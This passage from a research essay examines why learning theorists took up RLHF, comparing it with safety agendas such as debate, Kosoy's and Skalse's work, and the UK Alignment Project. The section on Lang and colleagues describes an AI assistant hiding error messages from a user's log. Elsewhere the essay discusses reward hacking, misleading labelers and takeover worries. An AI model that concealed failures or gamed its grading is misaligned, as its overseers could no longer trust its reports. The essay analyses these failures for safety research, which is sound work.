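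Alignment can also mean preventing severe harm from systems that people can't supervise. Suppose the bank lets an AI manage customers' savings, and the AI reports gains that don't exist. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a very similar case. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) reserves "alignment" for highly capable systems and their worst-case behavior, and uses "AI safety" for the wider effort to prevent harm. Navaie points out that a 99.9% success rate, which would be excellent in most AI research, could still leave a catastrophe in the other 0.1%.

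Zhu and colleagues open their paper by describing the alignment problem as steering learning algorithms toward human goals and interests. This description applies equally well to a helpful chatbot, a polite chatbot and an honest fund manager.

### The safety origins of RLHF

The best argument that safety concern mattered starts with the people who developed RLHF. In the same week of January 2023 that Zhu and colleagues posted their theorems, Paul Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay explaining why he had worked on the method between 2017 and 2020.

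Christiano had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align advanced AI was to have people evaluate its actions and train it toward the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought human evaluations were too expensive to train on, so they took no interest in these deeper problems. He worked on RLHF partly to overcome that objection, so that people would start working on solutions.

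Christiano's colleague Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 with a similar plan to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate between AI systems. Irving's team finished its first project on language models in 2019. Part of the team later began applying the results to products, which led to InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

People worried about advanced AI supplied the method, its loss function and much of its vocabulary. Christiano and John Schulman helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which two of the dueling-bandit teams cited before ChatGPT. Schulman also helped run the overoptimization experiment that Zhu and colleagues set out to explain. Without this group, theorists in 2023 would probably have had no such problem to solve, or would have met it later and in another form.

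But theorists can work on a problem without sharing the motives of the people who first posed it. Zermelo devised what we now call the Bradley-Terry model to rate players in chess tournaments, and using the model doesn't show that a theorist cares about chess.

Safety researchers disagreed about whether RLHF was good for safety. Some argued that it brought dangerous systems sooner by making AI more useful and profitable. Others feared that it would hide problems, because it trains a model to avoid behavior that looks bad to an evaluator but doesn't correct bad behavior that looks fine. Christiano replied that companies would have eventually adopted RLHF anyway, and that researchers need working systems to study realistic failures.

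One commenter, baffled by this so soon after ChatGPT, estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could talk to it and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought ordinary supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. In a footnote, he guessed that his own work at OpenAI might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

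The dispute is still hard to settle because neither side could rerun history without RLHF. If the commenter was right, though, safety concern and industry attention are parts of the same explanation, because people worried about AI built the method that led to the product, and the product attracted theorists who may never have shared that worry.

Christiano also warned that improving or studying RLHF isn't automatically alignment research. He wanted researchers to argue that their work addressed important failures. His examples of such work included making failures extremely rare, getting correct answers where overseers can't easily judge them, and creating small-scale examples of deceptive behavior to study. He didn't list the question theorists studied first, which was how many comparisons are needed to fit a reward. That question was close to the old objection about cost, which the 2017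 project had tested, and he considered that project surprisingly successful.

A learning theorist could have started with rare failures, which pose a classic statistical problem. If 30,000 test answers contain no failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. A chatbot that has a million conversations a day could still fail in about 100 of them.

In November 2026, Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *Sock puppets* (2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit flaws in the grading. This problem is related to the overoptimization that theorists began analyzing in 2023, but it is much more dangerous.

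### The reasons theorists gave

The eight theory papers discussed earlier give quite different reasons for their work. Only Zhu and colleagues begin with alignment as a goal in its own right.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhan and colleagues discuss safety in their introductions. Wang and colleagues start from the difficulty of designing a good reward function. They say preferences may be "more aligned with human values", but list this as one of several advantages, along with being easier to collect. Zhan and colleagues also start from the difficulty of finding the right numerical rewards, and they study fixed datasets because human feedback is slow and expensive.

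In the later papers, "alignment" mostly refers to a training step. Azar and coauthors question two approximations behind RLHF, one of which is that a numerical reward can stand in for pairwise preferences. Munos and coauthors object that reward models can't represent the full richness of human preferences. Xiong and colleagues want a theory closer to engineers' practice. Huang and colleagues want to prevent overoptimization, which is the closest of these aims to a safety concern. Xie and coauthors present exploration as a route to new and possibly superhuman capabilities, which would be an odd way to promote it if their main fear were AI too capable to supervise.

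Papers outside this group follow the same pattern. Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, cite the method's success in clinical trials, driving, robotics and language models. They then study it using an econometric model of forward-looking choice. Pace and Schölkopf (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, motivate their work with two practical problems. Rewards are hard to design, and learners often can't interact with the real environment.

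Few of these introductions mention safety, but that is weak evidence that it played a small part. "Rewards are hard to design" is a safety argument, and a theorist could believe it without using the word "safety". *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) says that learning goals from people can reduce reward hacking compared with rewards that engineers write by hand. Reviewers at theory conferences also give credit for addressing a gap in the literature, not for fearing a takeover. The opposite bias is possible too, since after ChatGPT a sentence about alignment was easy to add and made a paper sound important. Co-authors may also have had different motives that their shared introduction doesn't show.

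Talks and essays would be better evidence, but theorists seem to have produced few like Christiano's. Michael Jordan, the best-known author of Zhu and colleagues' paper, argued in a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, that AI imitating human intelligence was still very far off, and that the thrill and fear surrounding it drew attention from more pressing engineering problems. Someone with that view seems unlikely to have taken up RLHF to prevent an AI takeover. But Jordan may have changed his mind by 2023, and Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao may have had reasons of their own.

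### What the standard theorems assume

The assumptions in the theorems may be better evidence of motive than the introductions, because a theorist has to decide which difficulties to leave out. The standard theorems assume that every answer has a true reward and that labelers respond to it. They also assume that labelers' mistakes are random and that the chance of a mistake depends only on the gap in reward between answers. The true reward must also belong to the class of functions the learner considers. Li and colleagues, for example, require a class "rich enough" to contain it.

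Casper and 31 coauthors, many of them safety researchers, published their survey of problems with RLHF in July 2023, six months after work on this theory began. They classed 13 problems as "tractable" and 10 as "fundamental", meaning that fully solving those 10 would take a method that is no longer RLHF. In several of the problems, an assumption of the standard theorems fails.

| What the standard theorems assume | What can go wrong | Casper and colleagues' label |
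|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are random | Tired or hurried labelers make the same mistakes | Tractable |
| Labelers see everything that matters | Part of the AI's work is out of sight | Tractable |
| Labelers can judge what they see | Some tasks are too hard for people to evaluate | Fundamental |
| Labelers respond to true quality | An AI can mislead them | Fundamental |
| A reward in the class describes a person's values | Values depend on context and change over time | Fundamental |
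| One reward serves everyone | People disagree | Fundamental |

Careful labelers can also miss errors. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators of machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They also warn that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, which may raise their ratings.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this, just as it doesn't when labelers overrate long answers. The theorem on estimation error still holds, but the "true reward" in it is whatever reproduces the labelers' choices, whether or not they chose well.

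The standard measure of success, suboptimality, also suits product development better than preventing catastrophes, because it is an average over prompts. A policy that loses 0.01 points on every prompt has the same suboptimality as one that loses 10 points on one prompt in a thousand and nothing on the rest. A company might reasonably treat these as equal, but someone worried about severe harm would want a bound on the 10-point loss. Casper and colleagues note that RLHF seems to improve average behavior but that its effect on the worst cases is unclear.

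Theorists worked on two hard problems that Casper and colleagues call fundamental, disagreement between people and the exploitation of an imperfect reward. Voting theory already had tools for disagreement, and offline reinforcement learning had pessimism for imperfect rewards. Theorists gave less attention to cases where labelers can't judge an answer or the AI misleads them, for which they had no ready-made theory. They seem to have chosen problems more because they had suitable tools than because the problems were dangerous.

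Safety researchers also wanted some of the theorems that learning theorists were proving. Casper and colleagues call for work on the "consistency and convergence properties of RLHF" and on how different patterns of labeling error affect it. Zhu and colleagues had already shown that the reward estimate converges when errors are random. Casper and colleagues cite the Zhu paper, but only as an example of learning from rankings.

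### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Lang and colleagues dropped the assumption that evaluators see everything. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software by typing commands, and the user judges the assistant's work from a log. The assistant can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log.

Suppose an installation fails. With invented numbers, reporting the error is worth −1 to the user, and hiding it is worth −1.5 because the user has to discover the problem later. Leaving the computer alone would have been worth 0. A user who sees a log without errors thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant left the computer alone and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so the clean log looks worth $0.8\times0+0.2\times(-1.5)=-0.3$ on average.

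The general formula is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

Here $s$ is the full sequence of events, $O(s)$ is what the user sees of it, $G$ is the true value of a sequence, and $B$ is the probability the user assigns to each sequence that could have produced the log. Standard RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$. In the example, users prefer the clean log to the one that reports the error about 67% of the time, so the reward model scores hiding an error 0.7 points higher than reporting it, when hiding it is actually 0.5 points worse. Pessimism doesn't help, because the uncertainty in the estimate shrinks as the data grow.

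Lang and colleagues proved that this leads to two kinds of failure. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes its results look better than they are, as the assistant does when it hides errors. In overjustification, it sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, for instance by filling the log with needless detail to prove that it did the work. When what happened fully determines the log, a policy that is optimal by RLHF's measure but not truly optimal must show at least one of these failures.

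A learner that knew exactly what users believe could sometimes correct for those beliefs, and the comparisons would then determine the true values up to a constant. In other cases, some ambiguity remains however many comparisons people make. Suppose two events leave identical logs, users think them equally likely, and no other log suggests either one. Users would then value the log at 0 whether both events are worth 0 or one is worth 5 and the other −5. In the second case, an AI that picks the wrong event scores 10 points less than one that picks the right event.

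Casper and colleagues had listed hidden information as a tractable problem, presumably because better tools could show evaluators more. Showing them more is the only remedy in these cases, since more comparisons of the same logs would add nothing. Lang and colleagues still kept much of the standard theory, including Bradley-Terry noise and a single evaluator with fixed values. They call this optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad.

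*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, released later in 2024 by Fluri, Lang and coauthors, examines a different weakness, that a reward model can be accurate on average over its data and still produce a bad policy. Fluri and coauthors proved that, for a given data distribution, a small enough error guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed level of error, some realistic distributions allow a bad one. Similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the policy near its reference.

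Huang and colleagues, who started from offline reinforcement learning, reached a closely related conclusion about the KL penalty in the same year. Two groups with different backgrounds had found the same failure, so a paper's subject is also an imperfect guide to its authors' motives.

The authorship of this work is more revealing, because several of the researchers had close ties to AI safety before they wrote about hidden information. Most of Lang's coauthors worked at Berkeley, including Stuart Russell, whose 2019 book *Human Compatible* is about keeping control of advanced AI, and Anca Dragan, who also coauthored Casper and colleagues' survey. David Krueger coauthored both the survey and *Perils*. Joar Skalse, another coauthor of *Perils*, had led the work on what comparisons reveal about rewards that Lang and colleagues used as their starting point.

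The mathematics in this work was well within learning theorists' reach. The result on ambiguity is linear algebra, and reinforcement learning theorists have studied hidden states for decades. If learning theorists had chosen problems only for their fit with existing tools, more of them might have started with this work.

Some theorists came close. In 2024 Kausik and coauthors, including Aldo Pacchiano of the earlier work on dueling, published *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF*, but the hidden part of their model is something like the evaluator's mood, not the AI's conduct. Theorists had also questioned the standard model of the labeler before ChatGPT. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers people who judge a stretch of behavior by how far it falls short of the best possible decisions, instead of by the reward collected.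 Such people would rate a driver highly for being on the right road, even if the driver had gained nothing yet. With unlimited data, this model identifies the best policies, while the usual one can fail to.

Safety researchers have meanwhile borrowed from learning theory. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an AI that infers what a person wants by watching them while they are still learning how to get it. They assume that the person's average regret vanishes over time, a standard idea in bandit theory. They prove guarantees for some methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Russell is again an author, and all four authors are at Berkeley. Learning theorists' work on faster rates under the KL penalty, by contrast, kept the standard model of the labeler. On this evidence, the two groups adopted each other's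 tools more readily than each other's problems.

### Counting safety papers

Safety research as a whole grew quickly in these years. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers by title and abstract, drawn from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Their share rose most between 2023, with 160 safety papers, and 2024, with 580.

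The definition of safety research is fairly narrow. It covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, and this concern must be at least as important as the paper's other goals. General work on reliability doesn't count. The numbers depend heavily on this definition. Of 1,882 papers that another team had classed as safety research, Silva's first screening classed only 27% that way.

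The growth in safety papers shows that safety became a normal subject at major conferences, so a theorist who cared about it had less to fear from reviewers in 2025 than in 2020. But most of that growth came after the first theorems on RLHF, so only later theorists were joining an existing trend.

The count can't show why anyone wrote a paper. A student who fears a catastrophe and one who wants a job at an AI company may write the same abstract, and both kinds of student probably became more common after ChatGPT. Silva classifies learning theory as general machine learning unless a paper's abstract presents safety as a main goal. Zhu and colleagues' abstract doesn't mention safety or alignment, so their paper probably wouldn't count as safety research, despite its opening sentence. The study also leaves out preprints, journals and specialized theory conferences.

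The number of theory papers in safety research hardly grew. Silva's category for agent foundations and alignment theory fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 (about six papers) to 0.6% in 2025 (about eight).

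## Comparing RLHF with problems that drew more or fewer theorists

By early 2023, RLHF was famous, had some bearing on safety, and could be studied with learning theorists' tools. Its fame and the theory papers arrived almost together, so it is impossible to tell from RLHF's history alone which of these advantages mattered most. Other problems had only one or two of them, and comparing how many theorists worked on those problems can help show which mattered more.

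### Preference-based reinforcement learning before ChatGPT

Theorists could have worked on nearly the same mathematics between 2017 and 2022, before it was tied to a famous product, and a few did. Novoseller, Xu, Pacchiano and Chen and their coauthors published guarantees for learning from compared trajectories, in about one paper a year from 2019. At least seven prominent theory papers on RLHF followed in 2023, by Zhu, Zhan, Li, Wang, Azar, Munos and Xiong and their coauthors.

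The earlier period is an imperfect comparison because theorists lacked some of the tools. They developed pessimism for offline data mostly between 2020 and 2022, so Zhu and colleagues' paper would have been harder to write in 2018. Other results didn't depend on pessimism. For example, Wang and colleagues' interface between preferences and rewards relies mainly on confidence sets and the eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013, so someone could probably have proved a similar theorem years before ChatGPT.

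### Two safety agendas that few theorists joined

Vanessa Kosoy and Joar Skalse both apply learning theory to AI safety, and no popular product depends on the problems they study.

The goal of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems and defines what it means for the two to be aligned. Much of the work tries to avoid the realizability assumption, that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, argue that this assumption fails when the environment contains other agents as complex as the learner. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, and if Bob uses such a strategy,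 Alice's assumption is false.

Kosoy's alternative, introduced in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), is a bandit problem in which each hypothesis describes the environment only partly. For every action, the hypothesis gives a set of possible outcome distributions, and an adversary picks one of them in each round. The learner tries to do as well as someone who knows the true hypothesis but can't predict the adversary. Suppose that under the true hypothesis, action A's average reward is between 0.4 and 0.9, and B's is between 0.5 and 0.6. Regret is measured against the best guaranteed average, which is B's 0.5. A learner who plays B for 1,000 rounds and averages 0.55 has a regret of −50, even if A would have given 0.9 every time.

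Kosoy and Pathak study sets defined by unknown linear constraints. A simple version of their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid representing what it has learned about the constraints. It plays the action with the best worst-case reward according to that ellipsoid, enlarges the ellipsoid when the average outcome falls outside it, and has regret of order $T^{2/3}$. They also give an efficient algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, that is about 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. No algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt T$ rate, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits as a special case. Several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard.

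A bandit theorist would recognize the optimism, the ellipsoid and the $\sqrt T$ rate, but would find the sets of distributions and the worst-case benchmark less familiar. Kosoy has published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and at COLT, a leading conference on learning theory, so mainstream theorists can find the work. Even so, Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of Arb Research's annual catalogue of safety research, lists only six papers for the agenda in 2025. Arb names three people working on the agenda, but estimates that AI companies have the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff improving current models' behavior by optimizing their outputs, the category that includes RLHF.

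Skalse's agenda is closer to RLHF. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, which he wrote near the end of a PhD at Oxford, Skalse asks when it is safe to maximize a reward function that differs from the true one. Answering this requires a measure of how different two reward functions are, and comparing their values doesn't work. If two answers have true rewards of 0 and 1, a model that scores them 0 and 100 is far off numerically but picks the right answer. If the true rewards are 0 and 0.01, a model that scores them 0 and −0.01 is almost right numerically but picks the wrong one. Skalse and his coauthors have developed distances that ignore harmless differences such as scale, and used them to bound how much true reward a learner can lose.

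Skalse also wants to know how badly a learner fails when its model of people is wrong. For instance, an algorithm that infers people's goals from their behavior might assume that they discount the future at a constant rate when they give extra weight to the present. The reward it infers could then be slightly wrong or useless, and he thinks nobody should trust the method without knowing which.

These questions lead to convergence guarantees, generalization bounds and regret bounds, which mainstream theorists also prove. Much of Skalse's own work is about what even unlimited data can't reveal, whereas mainstream theorists more often study how much data a learner needs. He calls the agenda "very tractable" and thinks that if it got a bit more attention, researchers could develop a mathematical theory of specifying goals for AI in perhaps one to three years. Yet he says that not many people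 work on it. He lists seven papers that he wrote, contributed to or supervised, and a selection of seven by others. Skalse openly wants to recruit researchers, so he may be too optimistic about how easy progress would be, but he had already made progress on several of the questions himself.

### Verifiable rewards

Unlike these agendas, verifiable rewards have industry attention. They became famous in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 model largely by checking answers to math and coding problems. Several theorists who had worked on RLHF published on the subject that year.

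Tengyang Xie and Alexander Rakhlin, who also co-wrote the XPO paper, wrote *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (February 2025) with Zeyu Jia. The title responds to *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper in which OpenAI had people grade each step of a model's solutions. Checking only the final answer doesn't show which step went wrong, so learning from it seems much harder. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that, under standard assumptions about coverage, the extra data needed grows at most polynomially with the number of steps.

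In May 2025, Wenhao Zhan, Jason Lee and Wen Sun, three of the five authors of the 2023 paper on offline preferences, published a method called A\*-PO with Kianté Brantley and others. It uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference policy is correct with probability $p$, the best regularized value is

$$V^\star=\beta\log\left(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\right)$$

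In the earlier example, the reference policy named Cyril Ramaphosa 10% of the time and $\beta$ was 0.5, which gives $V^\star\approx0.25$. A\*-PO estimates this value before training by sampling answers from the reference policy. It then adjusts the policy $\pi$ until $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ matches the reward minus $V^\star$, which is 0.75 for Ramaphosa and −0.25 for Zuma. These are the same implicit rewards as in DPO, but A\*-PO obtains them without anyone comparing the two answers. Brantley and coauthors proved that the method can approach the best policy without a special exploration strategy.

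Dylan Foster and Audrey Huang had worked together on the chi-squared version of DPO. In *The Coverage Principle* (October 2025), they and their coauthors studied when pretraining gives good answers enough probability for later training to find them. This probability matters because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of solving it at least once.

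Wei Xiong, Tong Zhang and several of their coauthors from 2023 also moved, but their paper *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (April 2025) relied mainly on experiments rather than theorems. They found that training a model only on its own correct answers did nearly as well as the more complicated algorithm that DeepSeek had used.

These theorists moved within months of R1, while many questions about human comparisons were still open. That timing fits the explanation based on industry attention, but technical fit could also explain the move, because a checker supplies the numerical reward that most bandit theory assumes. Other theorists kept working on preferences and wrote the 2025 and 2026 papers on voting cycles, correlated tastes and distortion.

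Concern about safety is a weaker explanation for the move. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, define the alignment problem as the gap between the objective a developer cares about and the proxy used in training. They point out that a sound proof checker can remove this gap for a precisely stated theorem, since it accepts exactly what the developer wants, a valid proof. Software tests are less reliable, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. A theorist interested in flawed rewards could study such failures, but the papers above mostly assume that the checker is right.

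### Debate and complexity theory

AI debate came from safety researchers and attracted a different group of theorists. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which one won.

For example, suppose one AI gives a total for a list of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to check only one of them. The other AI disputes the total. The first must state the sum of each half of the list, and its opponent picks a half whose sum it disputes. If the original total was wrong and the two stated sums add up to it, at least one of those sums must be wrong too. After ten rounds of halving, a single number is left, and the judge checks it against the list.

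Irving and coauthors used complexity theory to work out which problems a judge could decide with the help of debate. They compared the judge to a computer that can solve only problems in P, those with efficient algorithms. If both sides play perfectly, such a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger and contains every problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Complexity theorists had studied computations that alternate between two opponents since the 1970s, so debate was familiar to them.

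The 2018 result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which left theorists a problem to work on. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. These protocols didn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater quickly produces a long argument containing an error that an honest opponent would need exponential time to find. In 2025 the three researchers, with Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, published a protocol called prover-estimator debate. One AI breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. If the answer isn't too sensitive to small errors in those estimates, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

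By 2026, debate had drawn prominent theorists. *Debate is efficient with your time*, cited in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), lists Ilan Newman and Mario Szegedy among its coauthors. Szegedy shared a Gödel Prize, one of theoretical computer science's highest awards, for work on proofs that a verifier can check by reading only a few bits. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras coauthored *Debate is efficient with your time* and both earlier papers, which means much of the growth came from three researchers finding new collaborators.

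Learning theorists took up debate much later. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) complain that earlier work assumed the debaters already knew how the judge would decide, and mostly ignored how debaters would learn to play the game. They also think an AI's main advantage over people is more likely to be knowledge that people haven't acquired than the ability to solve extremely hard computational problems, and that this makes learning central.

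They treat debate as online learning, in which a learner answers a series of questions and tries to make few mistakes. In one example, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round. If the proposer uses a good argument, the judge reaches the right verdict whatever the opponent says. If the argument is bad, the judge accepts the opponent's answer. The opponent's usual objective is to lose as few rounds as possible in the worst case. But in the worst case it loses every round whatever it does, so even an opponent that always agrees with the proposer counts as optimal.

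That agreeable opponent can keep the proposer from learning. A quarter of the time, the proposer starts with a wrong answer and a bad argument. The opponent agrees and the judge accepts the answer, so the proposer keeps giving it. The expected number of mistakes in $T$ rounds is therefore at least $T/4$. Lechner and colleagues propose measuring the opponent by regret instead, so that it isn't penalized for losing to arguments it couldn't refute. An opponent that always disagrees is then optimal, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5.

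In another example, competing debaters who minimize regret can be wrong in half the rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. But errors by the judge can greatly increase the number of mistakes even when debaters cooperate. Suppose a learner would make at most 10 mistakes with perfect feedback, but the feedback is wrong in 100 rounds. In ordinary online learning, it can keep its total to about 142, ignoring constants. In some debate problems, the total is instead proportional to the product of the two numbers, $10\times100$, or 1,000.

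Ruth Urner and Sivan Sabato, two of the paper's authors, are established learning theorists. Vinayak Pathak works at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, where Kosoy is also based. The paper begins with the difficulty of keeping more capable AI acting in people's interests, and uses methods that any specialist in online learning would know. So a lack of tools probably doesn't explain the eight-year delay after 2018. The delay may have more to do with how Irving and coauthors stated the problem, since they gave complexity theorists a class of problems to study but gave learning theorists nothing to estimate.

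### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has deliberately tried to attract theorists to AI safety. Its May 2025 research agenda describes sketching safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe, and looking for gaps in the sketches. AISI expects that many gaps can become well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science. It wants to find experts who don't yet work on alignment and pay them to solve these problems. It estimates that existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as were working on alignment.

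Irving, now AISI's chief scientist, did some of the recruiting. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025), Irving told users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that the institute wanted more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification, including people new to safety. The first person to reply to the post asked why complexity theory was included.

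The institute's main funding program for this plan is the Alignment Project, whose *Learning Theory* lists dozens of open questions on subjects including training dynamics, generalization, preference learning, worst-case robustness, the choice of training data and reward hacking. Some would be familiar to RLHF theorists. One is to split each RLHF update into a part that improves true value and a part that only improves the learned reward, then bound how far the two diverge over time. Another concerns rewards that depend on things the AI never observes directly, such as suffering or biodiversity. If the data can't identify such a reward exactly, a theorist might still find upper and lower limits on it that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions. Pessimism uses confidence sets in a similar way.

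Kosoy's work appears several times in the list. For example, the Alignment Project asks for an algorithm whose average regret shrinks toward zero even if some actions are irreversible and the true environment isn't among the learner's hypotheses. Standard theory often assumes that a learner can try every action and recover, which isn't true if one of them causes a disaster.

The Alignment Project was large by the standards of the field. It launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million, or about $20 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had given to technical alignment and oversight the year before. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent more than 800 applications.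 The institute shortlisted 101 and chose 60. By then, new backers had raised the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project later reported that grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

Several recipients were already well regarded in statistics, learning theory or economics. John Duchi, a Stanford statistician, leads a project with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari on what data an AI needs to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Van Roy, who helped invent the eluder dimension, also has a grant to model mathematically how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned AI. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported grants to Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying mechanism design, the study of how rules shape incentives, to the control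 of AI.

It is too early to judge the results, since most recipients had held their grants for less than a year by late 2026. Bergemann, Morris and Andrew Koh had posted *Mechanism design for alignment and control* by September. Australia's AI Safety Institute, one of the Alignment Project's backers, collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, though with separate support from the Australian government. The project has closed applications and doesn't expect to run a similar program in 2026, so some recipients may not keep working on safety.

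The 800 applications show that theorists and other researchers will at least consider safety problems when someone defines them clearly and offers money. It's unclear how many applicants changed subject, because some probably presented work they were already doing as alignment research. It's also hard to separate the effect of safety concern from that of industry, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all back the project, and every applicant had lived through more than two years of news about chatbots.

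Some theorists have restated alignment in their own terms without working from a government's list of problems. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, coauthor of a standard textbook on learning theory, and Amnon Shashua based their framework on PAC learning, the theory of how many examples a learner needs to be probably approximately correct. A developer writes many specific requirements instead of a single objective. For a driverless car, one requirement could limit collisions in rare hazards, and another could limit how far the car departs from ordinary human driving. The developer trains on some requirements and tests on others drawn from the same distribution.

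Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proved how much testing is enough to estimate the gap between performance on the training requirements and performance on all requirements. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, their simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples. This kind of calculation is standard in learning theory, but the developer still has the hard task of finding thousands of requirements that together represent what people want.

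### Ratings and uptake

The table rates each problem on the three explanations. Technical fit is high if existing proofs carry over with modest changes. Industry attention is high if companies use the method in popular products, and safety relevance is high if the problem is mainly about severe harm from AI that people can't easily supervise.

| Problem | Technical fit | Industry attention | Safety relevance | Uptake |
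|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF from 2023 | High | High | Medium | At least 7 prominent theory papers in 2023 |
| Preference-based reinforcement learning, 2017–2022 | High | Low | Medium | At least 4 papers with guarantees for trajectories |
| Kosoy's agenda | Medium | Low | High | 6 papers in 2025 |
| Skalse's agenda | Medium to high | Low | High | 7 papers he wrote, contributed to or supervised |
| Verifiable rewards from 2025 | High | High | Low to medium | At least 3 theory papers by former RLHF theorists in 2025 |
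| AI debate | High for complexity theory, medium for learning theory | Low to medium | High | At least 4 theory papers from 2023 to 2026 |
| Alignment Project | Varies by problem | Medium | High | Over 800 applications, 60 grants |

The numbers in the last column come from different kinds of counts, so only large differences are meaningful. The RLHF count covers a selection of well-known papers, while the Shallow Review list for Kosoy's agenda was meant to be complete. A full count for RLHF would be far higher.

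### Whether any one explanation is enough

Concern about safety wasn't enough to attract many learning theorists. Kosoy's and Skalse's agendas are both about alignment and use the language of learning theory, yet they stayed small. Some theorists may still have been worried about safety but never heard of either agenda, or thought other problems were more urgent.

Between 2017 and 2022, preference-based reinforcement learning produced about one paper a year with guarantees for trajectories, so technical fit alone wasn't enough to make the field grow either.

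Skalse's agenda attracted few people despite its fit and safety relevance. If the rating of its fit is right, those two qualities together weren't enough to draw many theorists, and RLHF had something more in 2023. The most obvious candidate is the attention that followed ChatGPT.

This comparison doesn't show that attention alone would have been enough, because the table includes no problem that had high attention but poor fit. The best evidence comes from within RLHF, where theorists wrote much more about labelers' random mistakes than about chatbots that mislead labelers. Attention seems to have drawn theorists to RLHF without determining which parts of it they studied.

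Seven cases is a small sample, and the cases differ in many ways besides the three in the table. Kosoy's agenda, for example, takes longer to learn than RLHF, and it began partly on internet forums that many academics don't read. But one good counterexample can refute the claim that a factor is always enough to attract theorists. The small sample is a bigger problem for positive claims, such as the claim that fit and attention together will always attract them.

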